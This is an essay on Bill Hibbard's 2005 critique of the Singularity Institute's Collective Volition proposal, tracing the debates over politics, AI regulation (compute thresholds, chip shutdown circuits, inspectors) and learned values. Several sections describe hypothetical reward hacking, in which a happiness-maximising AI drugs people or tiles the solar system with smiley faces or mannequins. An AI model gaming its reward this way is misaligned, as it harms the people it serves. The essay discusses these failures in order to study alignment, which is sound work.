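# Bill Hibbard's 2005 critique of the Singularity Institute's Collective Volition theory

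## What Collective Volition proposed, and how Hibbard came to criticise it

Collective Volition (CV) is a proposal about which goal to give the first superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued that the programmers should have the machine work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be, and then act on the answer. He argued against the programmers writing their own morality into it. The proposal is now known by that document's title, or CEV. A year and a half later, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Bill Hibbard (2005) objected that Yudkowsky ignored politics, had not said what would motivate the machine while it was still learning, and relied on two things that might not exist, an agreement among human wishes and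 a mathematical proof.

Hibbard was a scientist at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center in Madison and wrote *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), which set out his own plan for safe AI. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute (SIAI), a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the early 2010s. SIAI pursued what it called Friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity and stay good while the machine rewrites its own code. Both men posted to SL4, a mailing list for debating superintelligence. They were opponents there, but relations were good enough by December 2012 that SIAI gave one of Hibbard's safety papers a prize and he became a MIRI research associate, according to Hibbard's list of his own writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*.

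Much of the disagreement goes back to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out behaviours, receives a reward signal and shifts towards whatever earns more reward. Hibbard calls what motivates such a system its reinforcement value. On his account, a machine whose reinforcement value is human happiness learns to do what makes people happy. Hibbard (2003), in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, called reinforcement learning the essence of intelligence. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard's *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), a written exchange with SIAI's executive director, he explained that he had informally meant any agent that tries to maximise the sum of its future utility, with later amounts discounted. That definition includes many designs that a specialist would not call reinforcement learners, which matters when he complains that CV leaves reinforcement out.

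The two men also disagreed about how fast AI would improve. In a hard takeoff, a machine of roughly human ability redesigns itself, the improved version does the same, and superintelligence follows very quickly. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, suggested in May 2003 that their real disagreement was over whether to expect a hard takeoff, since a gradual or soft takeoff leaves time for regulation and peer review. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, the time when intelligence rises sharply to very high levels. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, wrote that programs incapable of rapid self-improvement were not the kind of AI he worried about, whoever owned them.

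### What the machine would work out

Yudkowsky split Friendly AI into three problems: keeping a goal fixed while the machine rewrites itself, specifying goals in a way that does not wipe out the human species by default, and choosing something nice for the machine to do. Collective Volition proposes an answer to the third problem, which he rated as middling in difficulty, but it contains no algorithm.

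Yudkowsky starts with the example of a man named Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and guesses that it is in box A, so he asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in one sense he wants box B, because it holds the diamond. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

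In a harder version of the example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what code a Friendly AI should run. He would need years of education to answer, and by the end he might have rejected most of what he believed at the start. But his present wishes still bear on the question. He would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even if he has never seen a paperclip. To work out such an answer for a real person, the AI needs a procedure, or "dynamic", that takes a model of the person's mind and whatever else the AI knows, and returns an estimate of the person's extrapolated volition.

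That procedure idealises people in four ways. It has them know more, as with the diamond. It has them think faster. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, for instance, would prefer a simpler rig after another week's thought. It makes them more the people they wished they were. For example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but a look inside his mind shows that he just hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded, so the AI would leave the murder out of his volition. Finally, the procedure has people grow up farther together, because nobody develops their views in isolation, and some of what makes people kinder comes from other people.

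The AI needs a definition of wisdom before it can tell which version of Fred is wiser, so asking a wiser Fred for that definition would be circular. It can instead work out what Fred would call wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then ask the version of Fred who meets that standard the same question, while tracking how much he differs from the original Fred.

Yudkowsky offered three measures of how far to trust the result, and admitted they were ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability. For example, there may be a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random or that the AI cannot compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would turn down a banana if he had one and complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. He would readily agree to a short-distance volition once it was explained.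 A medium-distance one would seem obvious to him only after long education and argument, and a long-distance one would baffle him.

When the AI considers billions of people instead of Fred alone, it looks for coherence, which means strong agreement among volitions that are neither muddled nor spread out, without strong disagreement. Coherence increases with the number of people who agree, how strongly they feel, and how settled their philosophy is. Opposition counts for less if it contradicts itself. A strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might therefore cancel a minor, muddled preference of 60%.

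Yudkowsky also proposed that saying "no" to one narrow slice of the future should take little consensus, while saying "yes" and steering humanity into one should take a lot. Distance, muddle and spread should weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". In his example, there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will place huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. This is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

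All this describes only the initial dynamic, the first procedure the AI runs. Its most important power is to replace itself. Once the AI has approximated humanity's volition, it can work out what code humanity would rather have running. That might be a better way of extrapolating, a legislative procedure, a constitution, or no Friendly AI at all. The programmers therefore need only a satisfactory first version, which the AI can use to find a better one. Two days after writing the rules about coherence, Yudkowsky realised that if every change needs broad compromise, the programmers' first guess becomes very hard to replace. He left the rules in the text but reclassified them as features of a pleasant future that might or might not belong in the initial dynamic. The 10% and 60% figures therefore illustrate his thinking in May 2004 rather than specify a design. He added that he might scrap the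 whole idea in 2005.

A month later, Yudkowsky (2004) refined the proposal on SL4 in *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*. An AI that aims to satisfy human wishes might alter people until their wishes were easy to satisfy. He wanted the AI to treat its decisions, including those about its own code, as an approximation of what extrapolated humanity would decide.

### Why not simply write the morality in?

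Yudkowsky was dismissive of the obvious alternative to CV, a short list of moral principles. He complained that nobody who proposed such a list had planned for it being wrong. He pointed out that buses were segregated within living memory, and that some practice that seems harmless today may seem as wrong to later generations as slavery does to us. Fixed principles would make such errors permanent. Under CV, the machine would already take into account any objection people would have on reflection to its planned actions, and it would replace itself or shut down if they would object to the whole scheme.

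Yudkowsky also argued from psychology, describing human values as a function U(x) that adds up components U₁(x), U₂(x), U₃(x) and so on, one for each of the hundreds of drives in the human mind. Ten commandments would at best give the machine slightly inaccurate copies of ten components, V₁(x) to V₁₀(x). Everything from U₁₁(x) to, say, U₂₄₅(x) would be missing, and the machine would violate those values, so people might end up perfectly safe but without any liberty. Yudkowsky conceded that real minds do not run on utility functions, but the point still holds that a list short enough for a person to write would leave out most of what people care about.

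Yudkowsky's argument about fairness is the best part of the document. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a superintelligence and honest enough to fear their own mistakes. They might accept an outsider's advice to distrust their present selves, extrapolate what they would think if they knew more, and include everyone on Earth, but telling them to adopt the outsider's values would be useless. Yudkowsky concluded that he should follow the same advice. If all careful builders reasoned this way, they would have little to fight over. But the argument can persuade only builders who already doubt themselves, and he excluded in advance those who just want to own the world. Hibbard thought corporations and governments would build the most powerful machines, and he did not expect them to doubt themselves.

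Leaving the principles out is also risky. If 80% of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish, they might vote to deprive the other 20% of any say, which Yudkowsky called "a real possibility" under CV as he then understood it. He still refused to add a bill of rights, because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Instead he proposed a Last Judge, an unusually tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome before the machine acted and could only approve or veto it. The programmers could also halt the project until the final launch, but they could not adjust the outcome. Even a veto made him uneasy, because a person from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might well have vetoed it, and he left open whether a finished theory would need a judge at all.

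### From the 2003 critique to the 2005 one

Hibbard was arguing with SIAI before CV existed. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, went after the institute's earlier guidelines and the longer work behind them, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He made four points:

1. SIAI failed to see the importance of politics. Corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and give them values of profit or power, and only a public movement that pushed for regulation could stop them.
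2. The guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous standards for them, so whoever built the AI could fill in the meaning.
3. SIAI defined friendliness through an analysis of human minds that only a superintelligence could carry out, and gave no rigorous standards for the values that would guide the machine's learning until then.
4. SIAI modelled intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, the updating of beliefs by the rules of probability. Hibbard held that this was not enough without sensory experience and reinforcement learning.

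Yudkowsky replied the next day and largely agreed about the gaps. He wrote that the theory was "confessedly incomplete" and would remain so until somebody could specify how to teach the AI. In the meantime, he said, a young AI should stay out of the real world or, if that proved impossible, do what its programmers told it. He still disagreed with Hibbard about Bayesian reasoning and politics. He thought reinforcement learning followed from Bayesian reasoning, and he rejected the picture of AI behind Hibbard's political argument.

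When Hibbard returned to the subject in December 2005, he credited CV and some recent SL4 messages with one improvement: the theory no longer leaned on undefined terms like "valid", "good" and "mistaken". That settled the second of his old complaints. The other three came back in some form under heading 1, and he added three new ones. In his numbering, the objections to CV are that it

- discounts politics before the singularity (1.1);
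- relies on a mature superintelligence to discover its values, without specifying what values motivate its development up to that point (1.2);
- confuses the theory of intelligence with the theory of friendliness (1.3);
- is inconsistent about how the machine will recognise human volition (2);
- envisions a "final" state of the human future (3);
- fails to address Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, in planning to prove that the AI's goal will never change (4).

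Hibbard aims the Gödel objection at SL4 messages more than at the CV document, which leaves out the technical side. One of those messages, which he abbreviates as TDFAI, is probably Yudkowsky's *Technical definitions of FAI* (2005). In it, Yudkowsky asks for an invariant, a property that the AI provably keeps through every self-modification. Objection 1.2 has some force, since Yudkowsky had admitted the gap in 2003 and CV did not fill it. But Hibbard went too far in suggesting that SIAI meant to do without anything like reinforcement learning, because the CV text lists "reinforcement criteria" among the choices the programmers would have to make.

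Hibbard's remedy was democratic regulation, though this is hardly apparent from the 2005 page alone. He predicts there that SIAI will lose the race to build AI, or lose control of its project to the U.S. government, but he does not set out what rules a government should impose. He argues for regulation in the 2003 critique, in the SL4 debate that followed (which included a draft regulation), and in a July 2005 essay, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*.

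### The record of replies

Unlike the 2003 page, which ends with links to the replies it received, the 2005 page links to none. A search of the SL4 archive for December 2005 and January 2006 found no thread about the critique, though it may have missed one. The search returned only one message from those months, Goertzel's *Re: Please Re-read CAFAI* (2005), which is about brain imaging and decision theory.

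In the 2004 document, Yudkowsky announced an odd rule for discussing CV on the SL4 list. Anyone who wanted to argue there about what CV would produce first had to donate to SIAI: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for a pass until the singularity. He feared that people would enjoy the speculation too much to do anything useful. Pointing out problems and discussing technical questions were free, so the fee does not explain silence about a critique like Hibbard's.

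The surviving exchanges date from May 2003 and June 2006. The later one began with *Re: Two draft papers*, in which Hibbard (2006) commented on Yudkowsky's draft chapter about AI risk. Yudkowsky (2006) defended the chapter in a reply with the same title. They argued over whether a machine that learned to value human smiles would fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard continued the dispute in *Reply to AIRisk*, and Yudkowsky returned to it in *Magical Categories*. Yudkowsky's defence of the chapter does not address the CV critique. The nearest thing to an answer to most of the 2005 objections is the document Hibbard was criticising, in which Yudkowsky had anticipated several of them.

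## Hibbard's case for politics and regulation, and the replies

In the 2004 document, Yudkowsky treats politics mainly as a distraction from the technical work. In Objection 1.1, Hibbard reasoned that if readers should not fight over the design of AI, all they can do is give SIAI their money and time, and the only path to safe AI is for SIAI to build it before anyone else. He found that hard to imagine with Google, IBM, Microsoft, the U.S. Department of Defense and the Japanese government competing. If SIAI succeeded anyway, he expected the U.S. government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they continued or published. He added that if the machine could not work out a reliable volition for humanity and declined to act, somebody else would build a superintelligence by another method.

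Hibbard presents the race as an implication of CV, but Yudkowsky nearly states it outright. Yudkowsky describes success as raising the money, solving the technical problems and launching the machine "all before anyone else throws something together" that only improves itself.

Hibbard's point about a machine that declines to act is harder to answer. Yudkowsky wrote that if the programmers called a halt, humanity would be no worse off than before. But he also warned that Moore's Law, the steady growth of computing power, kept lowering the skill needed to build a lethal AI, so a failed attempt would lose time. His fallback was to try again from a different starting point, such as an idealised generic human, perhaps three times in all, but none of those attempts would hold back a rival.

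### The Davida case

Hibbard took his precedent for a government seizure from Wisconsin, his own state. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose the device's principles to anyone but federal agents, or he would face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, according to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. The office gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. After protests and press coverage, it withdrew the order in June 1978.

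Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, wrote on behalf of the foundation that handled the university's patents. He does not name Davida, but the date and the university match. He wrote that the foundation never used the formal remedies, and that the order ended after the Milwaukee administration apparently intervened. He enclosed the secrecy order, in which the Patent Office warned that the order should not be taken as a sign that the government had adopted the invention or planned to.

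Hibbard therefore overstated the case when he wrote that a takeover was "exactly what happened" to Davida. The government threatened Davida with prison for publishing, but neither Wallerstein nor Bremer reports that it took over his work. Secrecy orders were also rare. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981), a patent official reported 107,409 applications and 243 secrecy orders in fiscal 1979. Of those 243 applications, 200 already carried classification markings when they arrived. The orders applied to patent applications, and SIAI had no need to file one.

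The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) attributes the Davida order to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes. In the early 1980s the NSA and academic cryptographers settled on an even milder approach, a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send the agency papers before publication. By the time Wallerstein wrote, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which the parties resolved. Davida was the only member of the study group behind the scheme to vote against it. Hibbard noted that the government had more or less given up suppressing cryptography. He could still reply that superintelligence matters far more to a government than a cipher does.

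### Why Hibbard wanted democratic control

Hibbard's positive argument is about equality. The social contract, the set of rights and obligations people share, has become more equal over the centuries, as slavery ended in most places and democracy and public schooling spread. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) attributed this partly to human social instincts and partly to people's roughly equal intelligence. Even the chess champion Garry Kasparov fits this account, because computers had already matched the skill that set him apart but were still far from matching the abilities he shared with everyone else.

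Superintelligent machines would end that rough equality. Hibbard wrote that a person can know about 200 others well, whereas a machine might know everyone and could use that knowledge to predict and manipulate markets and elections. Intelligent weapons would let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. But people can choose machines' values, though they could never choose human nature, so he thought those values would largely determine the new social contract.

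He then argued that politics would settle those values whether or not anyone wanted it to, because people in a high-stakes dispute use whatever power they have. He thought democracies handle such disputes better than other systems, but only when the public cares. Otherwise lobbyists usually decide. Hibbard therefore wanted a mass movement, like those for the environment and consumer safety, to push for regulation of the machines' values. He also wanted public research money, so that regulated projects could outcompete illegal ones, and treaties to extend the rules and the benefits to other countries.

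He called this a middle way between the transhumanists who wanted no rules and the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted society to give up the technology. Hibbard thought a ban would fail because people would want the benefits and secret projects would get easier over time. He also thought regulated superintelligent machines could help find those projects.

Hibbard admitted that a very fast rise in intelligence might not leave the public enough time for his plan. He was somewhat reassured that complex technologies tend to run late. He also expected that a superintelligence would need long contact with the human world to learn, and that this contact would be hard to hide.

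### Yudkowsky's replies

Hibbard based his attack on CV's politics on a section that he called confused. He read Yudkowsky as saying that designers with good intentions are as likely as those with evil ones to produce an unfriendly AI. In that section, Yudkowsky answered a question about what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI. He said that they would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, and that well-meaning researchers would do something just as fatal. He worried more about the researchers, because they had venture capital and were more likely to build an AI first.

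The paraphrase is fair but leaves out a condition. Yudkowsky argues that good intentions make no difference as long as nobody knows how to make a machine pursue the goal its builders meant. The skilled al-Qaeda programmers in his example offer hope of a decent outcome only because they also doubt themselves. He wrote "I honestly don't know" about whether several such careful projects would have anything left to fight over.

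Hibbard worried about a company or an army that had the skill to build an AI and no doubts about doing so. Yudkowsky had addressed that case in May 2003, during a long argument on SL4. He called it extremely implausible that anyone who wanted to take over the world would understand enough to build a working AI (*SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky 2003). He argued that anyone who could give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values that represented humanity, so people fighting over the values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". In his view, the danger was a mistake by people who thought AIs do as they are told. This is a weak reply to Hibbard, because owners don't need to understand the machine if they employ people who do. Hibbard had already said that the owners would set the values and the researchers would work for them.

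In the same message, Yudkowsky listed six assumptions he saw behind Hibbard's politics and rejected them all. Hibbard (2003) answered each one in the thread a day later.

| Assumption, as Yudkowsky put it | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term"; intelligence means understanding long-term effects |
| Power depends on computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Algorithms matter too, but powerful organisations will get hold of the essential ones |
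| There is no hard takeoff and no "first" AI | He had not claimed this, and his book covers how AIs evolve |
| Anyone can give an AI any morality | He never said that building safe AI was easy |
| Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | We expect this of them for nuclear power, and without it AI will be unsafe |
| Officials can understand the choices that set society against the builders | An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone's expense, and one built for victory may kill many people |

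Hibbard's answer on hard takeoff is not fully candid. Two weeks later, Hibbard (2003) told the list that if events moved faster than the government, it would be too late for regulation. His plan does depend on the slow start he expected.

The nuclear comparison is also weak, because engineers understand how a reactor works far better than anyone understands what goals a learning system will end up with. Hibbard gave a better answer in the later message, where he put the burden on designers to convince the regulators. A designer who could not explain a machine's goals would not get permission. He thought the chance of unsafe AI without regulation was close to 1, but he didn't want rules yet because he thought they would do harm until some project achieved a breakthrough.

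### One enforceable regulation

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe singularity more likely if a government tried to enforce it. He said no advocate of AI regulation had yet met this challenge. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied on 29 May. He first warned that he had no experience of law enforcement and that professionals would need to improve his draft, then gave it.

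Hibbard's rule would cover any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only reinforcement value. He guessed that N might be 10¹⁵, which he thought would exclude most ordinary software but include anything much smarter than a person. People could apply for exemptions for harmless programs above that threshold, and courts would settle disputes.

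Hibbard offered two ways to enforce it. Under the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the line. Under the looser one, private projects could get a licence, with inspectors embedded in their design teams. In both versions, the national academies of science and engineering would oversee reviews of every design.

Hibbard wanted to catch illegal projects by controlling chips, because chips are everywhere but few factories make them. Any chip faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N would contain a circuit that detects when the chip is working in a large cluster and shuts it down unless the owner holds an inspection certificate. Alternatively, governments could reserve such chips for inspected computing centres. Police could also recruit informers, because ambitious projects need many experts, who tend to quarrel.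 Treaties would ban military use of learning machines above the threshold, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections.

He listed ways the plan could fail. For example, someone might reach human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStations.

The draft is specific enough to count as an answer to the first half of the challenge. Yudkowsky attacked the second half. In a reply that Hibbard (2003) quoted the next day, he wrote that if he were passing regulations he would prohibit Hibbard's design, which he considered invariably fatal. Hibbard answered that a ban on reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence. Whether or not happiness is a safe value, Yudkowsky had found a real weakness in the draft. If the law requires every project to use one design and that design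 is wrong, every project that obeys the law fails in the same way.

Yudkowsky (2003) also criticized democracy itself, writing that it has "known bugs" and that Congress is dangerous because it cannot understand how little it knows. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and left readers to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or SIAI. In a later note at the end of his 2003 critique, Hibbard compared SIAI's attitude to that of Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to serve humanity while despising ordinary people.

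Hibbard was still calling for regulation in May 2006, when SIAI's allies were preparing the Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) complained that no speaker seemed likely to argue for regulation, and suggested the sociologist James Hughes as one who would. Hughes (2006) agreed the same day that discussions of superintelligence had neglected regulation. He spoke at the next year's summit, giving the talk *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (2007).

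In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006), Hibbard also asked whether SIAI meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone would enforce its design except through government. These questions restate objection 1.1, and CV contains no answer to the second.

### The draft's numbers today

Hibbard's threshold is now about the speed of a single chip. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, and its successor, the B200, is more than twice as fast. The supercomputer Hibbard gave in 2003 as an example of where machine intelligence would first appear ran at 4 × 10¹³, about a twenty-fifth the speed of one H100. He expected chips to stop improving at around 10¹² operations per second, which he thought would be plenty for home use.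 An ordinary phone now exceeds that. If enforced as written, his rule would apply to a university student training a small model on one H100, and his chip controls would cover ordinary phones.

Hibbard's N is a speed, whereas current laws set thresholds for the total number of operations used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶. A machine running at 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years, to reach the European threshold, and ten times as long to reach the Californian one. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would reach the European threshold in about twelve days. Inspectors can enforce a speed limit before anyone trains anything, but it affects many small users. A limit on total operations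 singles out the largest models, and developers can't get around it by running a slow machine for longer.

The laws also require much less than Hibbard asked for. Under the EU Act, developers above the threshold must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Neither law requires a licence to build a model or prescribes what the model should value.

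### Who turned out to be right about politics

Hibbard was right that SIAI would not build the first powerful AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make the leading American systems, and only Google was among the five rivals he named. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and Anthropic as a small breakaway from it, so small idealistic groups could become leading developers. They did so with billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which fits his claim that wealthy institutions would own the most powerful machines.

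His prediction of a seizure has held up less well. The U.S. government has mostly been a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It has also applied pressure, labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after the company refused to lift its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This coercion over military use is closer to Hibbard's fears than to Yudkowsky's, but Anthropic kept its models and continued operating.

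Hibbard moved from licences towards openness. His list of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, includes a 2008 paper called *Open Source AI*, a 2015 article calling for more transparent AI development and a 2016 petition. In June 2025 he added a link to a call for AI transparency by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. SB 53 is closer to these later writings than to the 2003 draft. The two halves of his programme conflict, since the outlaw projects that his chip controls were meant to stop could use a published design. Critics made a similar complaint in 2016, and he wrote a reply.

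The largest change has been in SIAI's position. In 2012 its director, Luke Muehlhauser, was already more willing than Hibbard to try to slow AI down. In their dialogue, Hibbard said slowing progress was impossible because companies, armies and medical researchers all wanted more of it. Muehlhauser thought it was very hard but possible. He suggested persuading key researchers or getting governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he worried that this might start an arms race.

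Yudkowsky went much further in *Time* magazine in March 2023, when he called for governments to shut down large computing clusters and cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. MIRI's Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty to that end in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its members, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and monitor any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, only sixteen times Hibbard's N.

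MIRI, the institute that Hibbard accused of ignoring politics, now proposes chip controls and international inspectors, much as he did in 2003. I think this settles the narrow dispute over whether safety needs governments in his favour. It does not vindicate the regulation he proposed, because MIRI wants governments to stop the development that he wanted them to supervise. His plan allowed a government project or a licensed company to pass his threshold and build a superintelligence with approved values, and he wrote in 2006 that it would be shameful to ban technologies that could give everyone a better life. MIRI's plan would not allow anyone to train anything above its threshold until the danger had passed.

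MIRI's inspectors would count chips and check what the chips were running, which officials can learn to do. Hibbard's inspectors would have to judge whether a new AI would want the right things. Yudkowsky objected in 2003 that officials cannot tell this from a design, and that objection still applies.

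## Whether an AI can learn what humans value from their happiness

Hibbard's draft regulation would have required every powerful learning machine to start with human happiness as its only value, so his plan depends on whether that value is safe. In his fullest description, from July 2005, the machine learns to recognise people and how happy they are, combines everyone's happiness into a single reward, and learns whatever behaviour increases that reward. He preferred happiness to a formula for well-being because it lets people judge their own lives.

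Hibbard used "happiness" to mean long-term satisfaction with life. A machine designed to maximize happiness over only the next hour might hand out drugs, so he wanted machines to learn what satisfies people over many years and to weight those years heavily.

The machine would also keep relearning what happiness looks like. In a 2004 passage that he later quoted on SL4, Hibbard described two sets of learning processes. One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the humans it already recognises agree with it. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded when those humans are happy. Hibbard expected technology to change people's bodies, so a fixed idea of what a human looks like would go out of date.

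To combine different people's happiness, Hibbard borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people ignorant of their own place in society would want to arrange it for the benefit of the worst off. Hibbard's machines would therefore try to raise the happiness of the least happy. Suppose one policy gives three people happiness scores of 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and another gives them 6, 6 and 5. A machine that adds up the scores would pick the first policy, by 20 to 17, but Hibbard's would pick the second, because the worst-off person gets 5 instead of 2. Hibbard hoped this rule would stop a majority from oppressing a minority.

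Hibbard noticed that a machine following the least-happy rule could raise the lowest score by letting the unhappiest person die. His fix was to keep counting the dead, at the lowest possible score. But the first death would then fix the minimum at the bottom of the scale permanently, and every policy would score the same under the rule. Hibbard saw a similar problem with living people whom nothing can console, and said only that machines should not neglect everyone else because of them. By June 2006, he was suggesting an average that gives extra weight to unhappiness, which avoids the problem.

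### Values for a machine that is still learning

Hibbard's machine has a reward from the start. In objection 1.2, Hibbard argued that CV has no comparable reward for the years before its machine matures. He added that human brains and evolution both depend on reinforcement, and that intelligence without it might be too inefficient to be physically possible.

The CV document does not fill this gap, which Yudkowsky had admitted in 2003, but it includes some precautions. If human volitions seem too unpredictable or contradictory, Yudkowsky's young AI leaves the question open and calls a programmer, or shuts down, instead of guessing. These precautions don't specify what the AI should try to do the rest of the time. Yudkowsky left the reinforcement criteria to the programmers, and mentioned training games in which teams of agents push billiard balls around.

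Yudkowsky had also told Hibbard that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning. On this view, a machine updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and then takes the action it expects to turn out best. If pulling a lever brings something good, the machine raises its estimate of the lever and pulls it more often, just as a reinforcement learner would. But the machine first needs a standard of what counts as good, and probability theory doesn't provide one, so Yudkowsky's point, even if correct, did not answer Hibbard's question about what machines should value.

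Hibbard's loose use of "reinforcement learning" weakens his other complaint, that SIAI meant to do without reinforcement. In June 2006 he counted evolution and the scientific method as reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky had complained that Hibbard would claim any missing ingredient as part of reinforcement learning. Under a definition that broad, a machine that learns to carry out Collective Volition also counts as a reinforcement learner.

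### Is extrapolation just prediction?

In objection 1.3, Hibbard argued that any intelligent machine predicts the future to serve its values, so extrapolation is part of being intelligent and does not belong in a theory of friendliness. Without extrapolation, he wrote, Collective Volition looks much like his own plan.

The two plans can still give opposite answers. Suppose Fred's best friend has been stealing from him, and Fred will be more satisfied with his life if he never finds out. A machine that serves Fred's predicted satisfaction would help to hide the theft. But if a better-informed Fred would want to be told, his extrapolated volition is to know. Both machines may predict perfectly, but one predicts how Fred will feel and the other predicts what he would want if he knew more. Someone has to choose which prediction a machine should act on, and making the machine more intelligent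 does not settle that choice.

Hibbard was right about the prediction itself. Yudkowsky wanted to define the question so that approximating the answer becomes "a question of simple fact", which ordinary reasoning can handle. That leaves the choice of which idealised version of Fred to consult, which is the part Yudkowsky cared about. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he italicised "Extrapolated" in CV's later name and rejected the idea that programmers should build in the goal of making people happy.

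Hibbard also said, wrongly, that CV echoed his view that unhappiness should count for more than happiness. Yudkowsky made it easier for humanity's volition to forbid something than to bring it about, whether or not anyone is unhappy. The two rules can conflict: if a few people have a miserable disease, and curing it means altering everyone's genes, Hibbard's weighting favours the cure, whereas Yudkowsky's rule favours the people who object to it. Yudkowsky also refused to build in a preference for positive emotions, for example by having the machine extrapolate compassion but not hatred. He reasoned that the machine should instead extrapolate people's own judgment that compassion is better than hatred.

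### The smiley faces

Objection 2 is part of a longer dispute. In May 2003, Hibbard proposed rewarding machines for the happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that a machine could earn this reward by giving people a happiness drug or by making quintillions of microscopic mannequins. He argued that the machine would seem to work until it was powerful enough to replace people with the mannequins.

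Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with hunger, loneliness and drug addiction. He wrote that babies first love their mothers for simple things like warmth and milk, and that richer values develop from this. He loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but this had never made him want to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

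In the 2004 document, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smiley faces, predicting that an AI trained on pictures of smiling humans would tile the solar system with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that this superintelligence would be worse than an ordinary person at recognising people. He also accused Yudkowsky of inconsistency, because the machine proposed in CV was supposed to recognise human screams.

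That accusation takes a figure of speech literally. Yudkowsky wrote "If we scream, the rules change" about people's objections to the machine's plans, which the machine would predict by modelling their minds. But Hibbard came close to a real gap, because CV's machine has to identify humans before it can model their minds, and Yudkowsky does not explain how. In his 2012 dialogue with Hibbard, Muehlhauser listed this among the unsolved problems, asking whether infants, people with brain injuries and uploaded minds count as human.

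The clearest exchange came in June 2006, after Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan to train a machine to recognise happiness and then hard-wire the result. Hibbard said he no longer supported the hard-wiring. He also asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness, and Yudkowsky said friendliness.

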